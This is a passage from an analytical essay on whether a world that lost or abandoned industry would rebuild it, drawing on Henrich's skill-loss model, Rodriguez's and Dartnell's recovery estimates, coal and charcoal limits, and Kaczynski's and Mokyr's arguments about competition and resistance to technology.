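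Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using the technology, but the parts of the system remain, so restarting is fairly easy. In strong decline, the parts are gone because someone has demolished the plant, the experts have died, or the law forbids a vital component. Recovery is then still possible but very difficult.

The United States has shown how quickly a country can lose practical knowledge it has stopped using. It held its last nuclear test of the Cold War era in 1992, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered the government to stay able to test again within two to three years. The laboratories kept people at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts to call on. But in 2021 a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The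 test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A former Los Alamos official quoted in the report said the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

So a rich government that wanted to keep a capability, and paid people to keep it, lost much of it in under thirty years. In a low-technology world nobody would be paying people to do this, and all industry would be in steep decline within a lifetime. Still, Ritchie does not believe any process can guarantee irreversibility. A state determined to have nuclear weapons again, whatever the time and cost, could probably build them.

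Another group of writers assumes that rearmament will always be possible and tries to make use of it. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea to an American government report of 1946. Its best-known version is Jonathan Schell's book *The Abolition* (1984). Schell argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and that this would make it safe to abolish them. Any country that broke the agreement would know that the others could rearm too, so "blueprint would deter blueprint". Later proposals had countries keeping enough parts and factories to rebuild an arsenal within months, weeks or even days.

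This literature and Ritchie seem to disagree mostly because they describe different situations. Schell wanted the disarmed countries to keep up considerable preparations to make weapons. Rearming in months is plausible only if somebody maintains those preparations, and Ford himself doubts that governments would maintain them well for long. He thinks relearning a sophisticated design after a long gap could be very hard, while a large, crude weapon like those of the 1940s would be much easier. One expert he interviewed compared this to the choice between rebuilding a modern fighter jet and rebuilding a biplane.

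The reconstitution writers are right that a world without industry could rebuild, and Ritchie is right about what it would have left to rebuild from. Ford's comparison also suggests that people would first try to recover the industry of 1800, which needed fewer specialists and less precise tools, before attempting that of 2026.

### When too few people practice a skill

A low-technology world might not even keep all the skills it started with. Henrich (2004) developed a mathematical model of how a population can lose a useful skill even though everyone tries to learn it from the best practitioner. *Model 9*, an online tutorial, explains the idea with fishhooks, which are hard to make well. A large population has many skilled makers, so the craft continues if a few of them die without teaching anyone, but in a small population the craft may be lost.

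Suppose that *N* people all copy the best fishhook-maker they know. Most of them do worse than the master, and the commonest result falls short by an amount *α*. Their results also vary, and *β* measures by how much. Occasionally a lucky or gifted learner does better than the master, and everyone in the next generation copies that person. With the distribution of results that Henrich chose, average skill changes in each generation by

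*β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*.

The skill improves if the population is larger than exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577) and decays if it is smaller. A modest increase in difficulty therefore requires a much larger population. About 620 people are enough to keep the skill from decaying if *α* is seven times *β*, but about 4,550 are needed if it is nine times *β*, and about 12,400 if it is ten times.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia around the start of the present warm period. Over the next 8,000 years or so, its people probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets, boomerangs and several other things their ancestors had made. The island had about 4,000 inhabitants in the eighteenth century, according to an article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Henrich concluded that the population had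 at some point become too small to pass on its more complex skills.

If Henrich is right, Kaczynski is wrong that people do not lose small-scale technology. Bone needles and fishing spears are small-scale, since any family could use them and making them takes no large organization. The mistake would strengthen Kaczynski's wider case, because a collapse could then take away more technology than he supposed.

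But both the model and the example are in dispute. Vaesen points out in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that Henrich makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. Henrich's distribution produces outstanding learners fairly often. If results followed a bell curve instead, the best learner's skill would rise more slowly with group size, so population size would make less difference. And if people learned from a parent or neighbor because they could not find or reach the island's best craftsman, a population of 4,000 would help them very little.

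Anthropologists also disagree about whether the Tasmanians suffered a loss at all. Dwight Read has argued that their simple tools were adequate for the island, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. People who stop fishing because they have found better food will stop making fishing spears without any failure of learning. Tasmania is also a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened there with a larger population.

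Even if Henrich is entirely right, Tasmania is a poor guide to a world of farming societies with hundreds of millions of people who trade and travel. Such a world could easily keep its ploughs and looms. The model is more relevant to specialized skills. *N* is the number of people who can learn from the same master, and for a difficult industrial craft that number has always been small. The United States had about fifty good nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s. Industrial societies manage with so few because schools, instruments and written records make each skill easier to copy, which lowers *α*. A collapse would both reduce the number of learners and take away those aids. Lens grinding or clockmaking might survive in a few large cities and disappear everywhere else.

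### Books, machines and ruins

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not expect written knowledge to disappear the way skill does. MacKenzie says explicit knowledge, which is anything people can put into words or symbols, cannot be lost once it is widely copied and stored, "barring social catastrophe". But social catastrophe is one of the main ways a world could end up without advanced technology.

Anything that exists only on a computer would become unreadable once the power failed for good. Paper would last longer, but much of what publishers printed between about 1850 and the late twentieth century is on acidic paper, which turns brittle within a century or so. Survival time increases only slowly with the number of copies. Suppose half the surviving copies of a manual disappear every 50 years and nobody makes new ones. After 500 years, a thousand copies would have dwindled to about one. A million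 copies would reach that point only 500 years later. A few might survive much longer in dry caves, as the Dead Sea Scrolls did, but somebody would have to find them and be able to read the language.

Over thousands of years, a text survives mainly because people keep copying it. Copyists tend to choose texts they use or revere, so they would be unlikely to copy a manual for a machine that no longer exists unless the manual had become sacred. Even faithful copying may not preserve the technology. Medieval monks copied the Roman architect Vitruvius's instructions for making concrete, yet western Europeans did not build with it on the Roman scale again for more than a thousand years.

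Another weakness of modern engineering handbooks is that they are written for readers who can buy steel and thermometers. They give the grade of steel to order and the temperature to set. A nineteenth-century book on building a blast furnace would be more useful to rebuilders than most of the books an engineer owns today, but far fewer copies of it exist.

Machines and ruins preserve information that nobody thought to write down. Someone who takes a gearbox apart can count the teeth on each wheel and see how the wheels fit together, but will find it much harder to tell how the steel was hardened. The British bomb team had an extreme version of this problem. Some members knew exactly what the finished plutonium parts should be like, but none knew how to make a crucible for melting the metal. People can sometimes work out a lost method from its products. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves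 to make flint tools, for example, although MacKenzie notes that nobody can be sure they do it as Stone Age people did. Rebuilders with one rusted turbine would be much worse off than these archaeologists, who had many finished tools to study and all the flint they wanted to practice on.

### Knowing that it works

The knowledge that industry is possible would be the easiest to preserve, because it fits in a sentence and people can pass it on without equipment or training.

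Knowing that something can be built is also very valuable. Before 1945 the Soviet government had only a modest program of atomic research, because it was not convinced that a bomb was worth the resources. After Hiroshima it gave the work top priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country of their size could build a bomb. The successful programs also showed others which approaches worked. The Soviet project could safely concentrate on plutonium at first, since everyone knew that a plutonium bomb had worked, while the Americans had pursued uranium just as urgently in case plutonium failed.

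Rebuilders would have the same two advantages. They would know that a steam engine is worth years of failed attempts, which no one could have known in 1650. They might also know that perpetual motion is hopeless and that coke can replace charcoal in an iron furnace. A few pages of such hints could save generations of searching, though the rebuilders would still have to learn to do the work.

Over a few thousand years this knowledge could turn into legend. People have long told stories about flying machines without treating them as instructions for building one. Ruins would make the stories more credible, at least while people could recognize a bridge or a dam as something their ancestors had built. A society that banned engines would also have to teach each generation what an engine was, so the ban would help preserve the idea.

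### Decades, centuries and longer

Working skill would go first. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the tacit knowledge of bomb design might vanish after about two generations without practice, and the American test program lost much of its readiness in half that time. Someone who was 25 when the factories closed could still give advice fifty years later, but could not train a machinist without a working lathe, so the skills of most industrial trades would probably last only a few decades. The ability to run a large enterprise would disappear even sooner, because it depends on thousands of specialists who know whom to ask about what, and it ends when they disperse.

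Printed books that nobody recopies could last for a few centuries, and so could machines whose workings people can still make out. Both would be most useful early on, while some readers had spoken to somebody who had done the work the books describe. Someone trying to rebuild 300 years after the technology was given up might get much less out of the same handbook than someone trying after 30 years.

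Small-scale technology could last as long as people kept using it, which in a large population could be thousands of years. It would include some things nobody had before the Industrial Revolution, such as better crop varieties and an understanding of how disease spreads. Texts could last as long if each generation had a reason to copy them. The basic principles of industry could too, since a few sentences about steam, coke and electricity are easy to pass on even when nobody can act on them.

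This is enough for the first premise only because the premise allows for rediscovery. People who started rebuilding within a generation of the collapse could recover a good deal from books and from old people who remembered the work. Those who started a thousand years later would know roughly what to build and that it had once worked, but would have to reinvent most of the rest.

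## How long would it take to rebuild industry?

Suppose a society of farmers wants industry back, has some old books and many ruins, and faces no interference from its neighbors. Estimates of how long it would need range from about a century to more than 30,000 years. Part of the spread comes from different starting points, because people who have to reinvent farming have further to go than people with Roman-level technology. The rest comes mostly from disagreement about luck, fuel, and how much it helps to know that industry is possible.

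The estimates also differ in the level of technology they count as recovery. Most writers on the subject have something like present-day technology in mind. But the low-technology state ends much earlier, at about the level of Britain in 1800, which a society can reach without electricity or plastics.

### Food, charcoal and iron

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell worked out the steps for rebuilding industry in *The Knowledge*, a popular book written as a manual for survivors. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher he supervised, summarizes them in a draft about whether humanity would recover from a collapse.

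Rebuilding industry would first take surplus food, because farmers would have to feed the miners and smiths. Farmers can raise their yields a lot with crop rotation, manure, wood ash for potassium and crushed bones for phosphorus. If they also have good ploughs and seed drills, Rodriguez expects one farm worker to feed five other people, close to what British farmers achieved after Britain's agricultural revolution. In most earlier societies, more than half of all workers farmed.

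A society can get stuck at this point because a village that grows barely enough to live on can't risk its harvest on a new method. It keeps the old method and stays small, and a small population comes up with few new ideas. Rodriguez thinks that this trap probably slowed our ancestors, but that survivors with books and examples to copy would mostly avoid it.

Iron comes next, and for a long time people could get it from scrap. Gizmodo's *Everything You Need to Know to Rebuild Civilization from Scratch*, an excerpt from Dartnell's book, explains that iron is so useful to people who are starting again because it softens when hot, so a smith can use iron tools to make more iron tools. To harden a steel blade, the smith heats it red-hot, until a magnet no longer sticks to it, then plunges it into water or oil. The smith then reheats it more gently so that it won't shatter.

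When the scrap ran out, people would have to smelt ore. They would fill a furnace with layers of charcoal, crushed ore and a little limestone, and blow air through it. The burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which pulls the oxygen out of the ore and leaves metal. The limestone helps the waste rock melt and run off. Rust can also be used as ore. Dartnell told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours in an interview that people could smelt a skyscraper's steel frame after a thousand years, using methods from the 1600s and 1700s.

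The difficulty is getting iron hot enough to melt, which medieval European forges could not do, as Baum and colleagues point out. A smith can hammer a ploughshare out of softened iron, but an engine cylinder has to be cast from molten iron. So rebuilders would need a tall furnace, strong bellows, probably a waterwheel to work them, and woodcutters to supply charcoal.

### Machine tools, chemicals and electricity

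A steam engine also needs a piston that fits its cylinder closely from end to end. James Watt had a good design for years before John Wilkinson's boring machine gave him an accurate cylinder. Cruder engines had pumped water from mines since 1712, but a society that wants engines in large numbers needs machines that cut metal accurately.

Dave Gingery, a machinist in Springfield, Missouri, made a set of machine tools from rubbish. *Bootstrapping the Industrial Age* describes how he put a can of barbecue charcoal in a bucket of sand, forced air into it with a fan, and melted scrap aluminum in a small crucible. He poured the metal into molds of wet sand. The first machine to build this way is a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. According to Gizmodo, a lathe can make every part of another lathe, and a half-finished one can make the parts it still lacks. Its owner can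 then build a milling machine, which can make almost anything else.

Gingery started with advantages, though. Nobody could produce aluminum in bulk until the late nineteenth century, when electricity became cheap, so rebuilders would have only what they could scavenge. They would also hope to scavenge a long, accurate screw. A lathe uses one to move its cutting tool at a steady rate, and it is extremely hard to cut an even thread without it. By Rodriguez's account, the first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. A rebuilder who found one in good condition could skip those centuries and use it to make more.

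Some basic chemicals are easy to make. People can roast limestone or seashells to make quicklime for mortar, and wash alkalis out of wood ash to make soap and glass. If they heat wood in a closed metal vessel and cool the fumes, they get acetone, methanol, turpentine and pitch. Sulfuric acid, which goes into fertilizers, explosives and batteries, would be harder to make than it was the first time, because miners have taken most of the sulfur from the easily reached volcanic deposits. Rebuilders could get sulfur by roasting pyrite, a common mineral, but they would need to know a good deal of chemistry. A shortage of acid would hold back chemistry and farming more than it would hold back steam engines.

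Generating electricity is simple in principle, since it only requires spinning a magnet inside a coil of wire. During the Bosnian War, people made floating generators out of car alternators. When researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill, it produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would light a village, but it is less than the average American's yearly energy use, which is about 90,000 kilowatt-hours in all forms.

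No single step looks impossible, but most of this technology depends on large-scale social organization. For example, the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build an electric toaster by himself, starting with ore, and it worked for thirty seconds, according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*.

### Where the estimates come from

Rodriguez imagines rerunning history many times from the beginning of farming and estimates how long the conditions for an industrial revolution would take to come together, rather than adding up the time for each step. In her model, they are equally likely to come together in any year. Her best guess is 10,000 years on average, roughly what it took in reality, with 90 percent of histories falling between 500 and 30,000 years. In her pessimistic version, Britain was so lucky that only one history in ten would have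 industrialized as early as ours did, and the average is about 90,000 years.

(There is a small slip in the best guess. She describes it as a model in which half of all histories have industrialized by year 10,000, but her range fits a model in which 63 percent have. With half, the range would be about 740 to 43,000 years.)

She then estimates how much faster development would be for people who come after an industrial civilization. She expresses this as a multiplier, where 2 means twice as fast.

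| What would change the pace | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Leftover equipment and materials, less the fuel and ore already used | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and memory | 1.1 to 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

She rounds this speed-up to between 3 and 90 times. Dividing her two averages by it, she gets a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

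Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method, and she calls that part very speculative. Without it, the speed-up would be a factor of about 0.5 to 9, and the best guess would become 1,100 to 18,000 years. People who had lived as farmers for a thousand years might well have lost those values, and people who gave up industry on purpose might have rejected some of them at the start. The final ranges also leave out chance variation, because they come from dividing averages. In a model like hers, if rebuilding takes 3,700 years on average, one world in twenty will still not have rebuilt after 11,000 years.

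If the chance is the same every year, as she assumes, each of her figures implies a hazard rate for the low-technology state.

| Average time to rebuild | Chance that the low-technology state lasts 500 years | Chance that it lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 1,000 years | 61% | 0.005% |
| 3,700 years | 87% | 7% |
| 33,000 years | 98% | 74% |

So even an author who expects humanity to recover has a pessimistic case in which a low-technology world would probably last longer than farming has existed, without anyone trying to preserve it.

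Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She also thought stagnation somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Between writing and posting the draft, she had sounded more confident. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives her best guess as a couple of thousand years at the longest.

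Another method is to add up how long each stage took in the past. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) compared 23 historical sequences from different regions and found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from simple to complex. The change from a complex farming society to an industrial one took perhaps 500 years, counting from about 1500, when the share of Europeans working on the land began to fall. The total is about 5,000 years. One version of this sum that allows for uncertainty at each stage gives a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years.

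That total applies to people who start as foragers. In a world of societies like Rome, the first two stages are already over, which leaves 500 years. But the method measures only how long a stage takes once it has begun. Rome was a complex society, and it did not industrialize in the next thousand years.

Baum and colleagues don't estimate how many years it would take. They sketch the probabilities by hand to show that their estimates are tentative. They think farming would quite possibly survive a catastrophe and, if it didn't, would very probably return. If industry disappeared, they give comparable probabilities to its returning and to its never returning. If it does return, they expect this will probably happen early, while people still have some of the old habits of thought.

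Rodriguez's model cannot show people surviving indefinitely without rebuilding industry, because it assumes a constant hazard rate for industry's return. Under that assumption, industry eventually returns unless people die out first.

### Would extinction come first?

A low-technology world could also end if everyone in it died. It would have no way to deflect an asteroid, and a supervolcano might ruin its harvests for years. Rodriguez therefore treats recovery as a race against natural extinction. She takes her main figure for that risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who calculated it as a likely upper limit from how long the genus *Homo* has survived.

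If rebuilding takes exactly *T* years, the chance that humanity survives long enough to finish is exp(−*T*/870,000), which is 99.99 percent for 100 years and about 96 percent for 33,000. She gives 97 percent for the longer time, apparently because she used 30,000 years and a slightly different formula, 870,000/(870,000 + *T*). Her formula is correct if the rebuilding time is random and *T* is its average. The two formulas give nearly the same result when the risk of extinction is this low.

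The choice of formula matters a great deal when the risk is higher. Using only the survival of our own species, which is much younger, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could say with near certainty only that the risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that risk, the chance of finishing a 33,000-year recovery would be about 9 percent by the first formula and 30 percent by the second. They thought the true risk was probably much lower, so this is close to a worst case.

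So if industry can return within a few thousand years, natural extinction is unlikely to come first. But the 96 percent figure assumes that people who survive for *T* years will rebuild it. If half of all low-technology worlds could never rebuild, as the sketch by Baum and colleagues roughly suggests, the overall chance of recovery would be about 48 percent, and in nearly all the failures people would survive without rebuilding industry.

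### Was the Industrial Revolution a lucky accident?

People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Near East, China and the Americas, but industry started only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Other countries seem to have had many of the same conditions, such as Bengal, which had a large and sophisticated textile industry. If several societies came close and only one succeeded, success may have depended on a rare combination of conditions that survivors could not count on having again.

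Historians disagree about which combination of conditions led to the Industrial Revolution. Baum and colleagues compare two main explanations. Robert Allen argues that British workers were expensive while energy and capital were cheap, so it paid to invent machines that burned coal and saved labor. Joel Mokyr emphasizes the ideas of the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution, whose results reached entrepreneurs in a country with institutions that let them profit. Nicholas Crafts suggests that both may have mattered. A later society is less likely to meet all the necessary conditions at the same time if there are more of them.

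Some economic historians think industry nearly began much earlier than it did. Rodriguez cites Eric Jones, who sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution in China under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127. China then had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons. The number of registered households nearly tripled in 120 years, and iron output rose sharply. Rome around the first century had a growing population, long-distance trade, secure property and increasing use of coal. If only wars and politics stopped these societies from industrializing, a world with many like them would have a good chance of doing so within a few thousand years.

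Rome and Song China are ambiguous cases, because a society that stops short of industrializing may have been unlucky or may have lacked something essential. Neither had a steam engine that could do useful work, and nobody knows whether another peaceful century would have produced one.

Industry began only once, but that is weaker evidence of luck than it looks. Farming spread slowly enough for people on different continents to invent it independently, thousands of years apart. Railways reached India within about thirty years of the first ones in England. Baum and colleagues note in passing that if industry always spreads this fast, the first case will nearly always prevent a second, however easy industry is to invent. The Americas had almost no contact with the rest of the world until 1492, but Europe had no industry by then either.

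The strongest remaining evidence is that going from farming to industry took ten thousand years the first time, but this is a single observation, and it could be typical, unusually short or unusually long. Baum and colleagues are also pessimistic because the warm periods between ice ages last only about 15,000 years, which may not give a farming society time for many tries. Yet the studies they cite project that greenhouse gases will extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years. If farming can cope with the heat, rebuilders would have much longer than their ancestors did.

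### Coal, wood and scrap

The best-known argument that industry can't be built twice comes from the astronomer Fred Hoyle's *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964). Hoyle argued that each planet gets "one chance, and one chance only" to develop high technology. If humans failed, he wrote, another intelligent species couldn't take over, because the coal, the oil and the richest ores would be gone, and no species could climb from primitive conditions to high technology without them.

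Hoyle is probably wrong about metals, at least for human survivors. Mining moves metal from the ground to the cities, and most of it is still there, in purer form than in the ore. People living a thousand years after a collapse would find plenty of it, though a species that evolved fifty million years from now might find little.

He is only partly right about fuel. Most of the easily reached oil has gone. Dartnell doubts that rebuilders could get much of what remains, but he told 80,000 Hours that a lot of coal still lies close to the surface, in China and Russia for example. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States, an open pit that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Its owners use gigantic machines to strip off the soil and rock, and people with picks and carts would get far less. They would also have to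 live near the coal, because it is expensive to move without railways. Even so, the world has not used up the coal that an early industrial society would need, though it might have if the collapse came a century or two from now.

People could "maybe" manage without coal, "but it would be extremely difficult", Dartnell wrote in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, as the Long Now Foundation reports. Wind and water can turn machines and generators, but they are much less help with smelting iron or making cement and glass, which take intense heat. For that, Dartnell wrote in the passage that Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) reprints, "there are few good options but to burn stuff." Mirrors that concentrate sunlight struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace, and solar panels would come far too late because their silicon has to be almost as pure as a computer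 chip's.

A society rebuilding industry could make iron and steel with charcoal instead of coal, as companies in Brazil already do on an industrial scale. But land limits how much charcoal it could produce. If a ton of iron takes two tons of charcoal, made from ten tons of wood, and a hectare of managed woodland grows four tons of wood a year, then each ton of iron made per year requires 2.5 hectares. At that rate, the roughly 200,000 tons of iron Britain made in 1800 would have needed about 2 percent of its land. The more than 2 million tons it made in 1850 would have needed about a quarter.

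Charcoal could supply enough iron to end the low-technology state, but an industry that depended on it would soon run short of woodland. After a collapse that killed most people, forests would grow back over the empty farms within a decade or two. Fuel would be plentiful at first, but farmers would want the land again as the population recovered. Dartnell notes that wood was becoming expensive near English towns under Elizabeth I, and that this helped push people toward coal. Rebuilders without coal would have no comparable substitute for wood.

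For this reason Baum and colleagues expect a second industrial civilization to be smaller than ours. Rodriguez expects scarcity only to slow the rebuilding of industry, but one reader of the draft suggested that it could prevent industry from taking off. If fuel and ore are expensive, the economy may grow no faster than the population, and people would then stay as poor as before, however good their machines.

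She does accept that the reserves are finite. She thinks there is enough for one recovery, or perhaps a few, but is much less sure about many. Each industrial period would burn more of the easily reached coal and scatter more of the metal, so a world that kept industrializing and collapsing could end up in a permanent low-technology state, even if it recovered from the first few collapses.

### When people know what they are aiming for

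Re-runs of history are a poor model for rebuilding in one respect, because the people in them don't know which technologies they are working towards. Dartnell thinks this ignorance caused much of the delay in history. He made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and argues that only ignorance stopped the Romans from grinding such glass into lenses and building a microscope.

Another reader of Rodriguez's draft took this argument further and estimated that rebuilding industry would take about 200 years, even starting from foraging. Survivors might need a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to work through the old diagrams and machines. On this view, inventing things took up most of the time in our own history, and few rulers thought invention worth paying for, whereas a king who knew that his grandson could have bombers would be more willing to fund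 the work.

Two hundred years seems too short, unless the work starts while people who remember industry are still alive. Newly industrialized countries have changed very fast. China, for example, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to about 25 percent in roughly fifty years, but it could buy machines from abroad and send students to learn from people who used them, and rebuilders could do neither. The Soviet nuclear bomb project is a closer comparison, and even a detailed description of the finished weapon saved it little or no time.

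How much the knowledge helps also depends on why industry was late the first time. If Mokyr is right, it was late mostly for lack of ideas, and rebuilders would start with many of the ideas that Britain had needed centuries to develop. If Allen is right, machines spread because they were cheaper than workers, so knowing how to build them would help less where labor was cheap.

Soon after a catastrophe, prices would encourage survivors to rebuild industry. With most people dead, workers would be scarce and wood cheap, so labor-saving machines would be worth having. How long this lasted would depend on the birth rate. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez calculates that a population that had lost 90 percent of its people could recover in about 100 years at the fastest growth the world has ever seen, or in about 240 years at the pace of earlier farming societies. The 240-year estimate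 looks too short. By Bostrom's figures, the world's population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year between the year 1 and 1835, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 2,600 years. Survivors with empty land and some idea of hygiene would presumably multiply faster than that, so the favorable period might last several centuries.

A world that had given up industry in an orderly way might never have such a period. If its population had settled at the number the land could feed, wages would be low and all the woodland would be owned. Even someone who knew how to build a steam pump might find it cheaper to hire men with buckets.

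## Who would try to rebuild, and would they overtake everyone else?

Cheap labor would remove one reason to build engines, but people might still want industry for the sake of their children, harvests or armies. The instability argument also requires these people to become too strong for everyone else to suppress.

### What people would be missing

Before industry, about half of all children died before they grew up. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates from places as far apart as Peru and Mallorca, and they vary little. Across 17 hunter-gatherer societies, an average of 49 percent of children died. In Sweden between 1750 and 1780, 40 percent died before age 15. Worldwide, the figure is now about 4 percent. Life expectancy at birth was 23 years at one Iron Age site in Mallorca, compared with about 73 worldwide today, although people there who survived childhood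 could expect to live well past 23.

In one Bavarian village after 1750, married women had 5.6 children on average and lost 2.8 of them. In Sweden today, there is about one child death for every 170 women, according to Our World in Data's *Parents losing their child*.

Some of this improvement would survive without factories, because people could still practice basic hygiene and use cowpox to protect children from smallpox. If they did, they would probably lose far fewer than half their children, and they would have less reason to rebuild. But they could not make antibiotics in large quantities.

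Food would be a more urgent problem. About 48 percent of the world's people depend on synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, according to Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026). That is roughly 3.9 billion people. The share was read off a graph from 2008 and assumed not to have changed since, but a separate estimate for 2019 is almost the same. Older methods could not fill the gap. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) explains that manure mostly returns nitrogen that crops took from the soil. Beans and peas add nitrogen from the air, but in western Europe in the late nineteenth century they yielded less than half as much as cereals.

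### People who remember and people who never knew

People who lost their fertilizer while the population was still high would be rebuilding to stay alive. Their great-grandchildren would not have that reason, because by then the population would have fallen to what the land could feed. Later generations would still have hungry years, but fertilizer factories would be a distant solution. Fritz Haber only worked out how to make ammonia from air in 1908, almost two centuries after the first working steam engines.

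Children would go on dying in every generation, but people who have never known anything else may think this is normal. Before industry, nobody could have imagined today's survival rates. Descendants in a low-technology world might have a book or a family story about a time when nearly every child lived, but to act on it, they would have to believe it and understand how lathes and blast furnaces had helped children survive. Even then, parents who had lost children would have more reason to look for a better healer than to dig a mine.

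Even Kaczynski granted that industry had greatly lengthened life in rich countries, though he thought the loss of freedom and dignity outweighed the gain. In a population of hundreds of millions, some people would surely agree that industry had lengthened life but disagree that the loss outweighed it.

But the people with the most to gain from rebuilding would mostly be too poor to attempt it. Kings and great landowners would have the spare grain to feed miners. They are likely to care more about defeating other kings than about reducing infant mortality, so power may be the most important motive for rebuilding.

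### Kaczynski's competing kingdoms

In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2020) built a general theory on the competition for power. It concerns self-propagating systems, his term for things that tend to promote their own survival and growth, such as wolf packs, corporations and nations. The systems best suited to survive tend to survive, which he admits is a tautology. His more substantial claim is that, in the short term, natural selection favors systems that pursue immediate advantage with little or no regard for long-term consequences.

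In one thought experiment, several small rival kingdoms share a forested region. A kingdom that clears more forest can grow more food and raise more soldiers, so it conquers neighbors that spare their trees. The kingdoms that clear recklessly end up with the whole region, but eventually the loss of the forest ruins the land and they all collapse. A king who foresaw this and spared his trees would have been conquered before the collapse.

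If engines give a kingdom an advantage, as cleared land does, then by the same reasoning industry will return, because a kingdom that kept the ban would fall to one that broke it. A single ruler could not easily hold all the kingdoms together, either. Kaczynski argues that transport and communication limit the size of any empire, and that pre-industrial empires tended to break up once they reached that limit.

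He also argues that no society can plan its own long-term development, because even an absolute ruler depends on people who want other things. In 1069 the Chinese emperor Shenzong gave the reformer Wang Anshi full power to carry out his ideas. The people whose interests Wang threatened resisted so fiercely that he resigned for good in 1076. Within eight years of the emperor's death in 1085, officials had dropped or drastically changed most of the reforms. Even a ruler who succeeded would need an heir with almost identical values, and so would each heir after that.

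Kaczynski considers projects like a planned low-technology world hopeless. Somebody would have to keep every kingdom away from industry for centuries, although each could gain by cheating. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, finds the same problem at the start of Kaczynski's revolution. By Kaczynski's own account, unless every country shut down its industry together, those that kept theirs would gain an advantage over the rest. The first country to start again three hundred years later would gain the same advantage. Kaczynski can consistently hope for a long interruption, which is all his manifesto predicted, but not for a world that gives up industry permanently and by design.

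Kaczynski concedes that he can't prove his propositions. Even if they are true, they are a weaker objection to a low-technology world that nobody planned. Farming societies competed for thousands of years before any of them industrialized.

His emphasis on the short term also creates a problem for rebuilders. A king who spends a tenth of the harvest on miners and failed boilers will be weaker next summer than a neighbor who spends it on archers. If the boilers make the kingdom stronger only after fifty years, he is in the same position as the king who spared his trees. Competition would lead to industry only if nearly every step fairly soon returned as much as the kingdom put into it. Kingdoms that cleared their forests for farmland would also destroy the charcoal supply that a new iron industry might need.

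### Craftsmen and rulers with something to lose

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has spent much of his career studying why societies reject useful inventions. He starts from Cardwell's law, the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no society stays technologically creative for long. *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (Mokyr, 1994) traces this to politics, because people who expect to lose from an invention try to use the political system to suppress it. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) calls progress in any one society "temporary and vulnerable" and treats very slow change as the historical rule.

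Owners of old machines resist new ones less often than expected, because they can buy the new ones themselves. In Lancashire, mill owners with valuable river sites lost money when steam replaced water power, but they made up for it by buying steam engines. A weaver who has spent twenty years learning a trade, however, cannot exchange that skill for another. In many European cities, craft guilds came to enforce existing methods, although some had begun by providing training and mutual insurance.

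*Innovation and Its Enemies* (Mokyr, 1996) describes three ways a society can decide on a new technique. It can leave the choice to the market, give it to some authority (such as a parliament, a dictator or a mob), or hold a vote. Most societies use a mixture, and people who would lose in the market try to move the decision elsewhere. Mokyr argues that their resistance is usually rational and can even be a useful source of stability.

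Workers protecting their livelihoods would slow rebuilding in a low-technology world even without an ideology against technology. Hand spinners would oppose a spinning mill even if they had never heard of the earlier catastrophe. Each new generation of spinners would have the same reason to oppose it, whereas memories of a catastrophe fade. But a guild controls only its own town, so the mill's owner could move to the next valley.

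Rulers can block technology over a much larger area. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers do this because economic change can make them lose power, even though a richer country pays more tax. Railways and factories bring workers together in towns and create rich people whose wealth doesn't depend on the crown.

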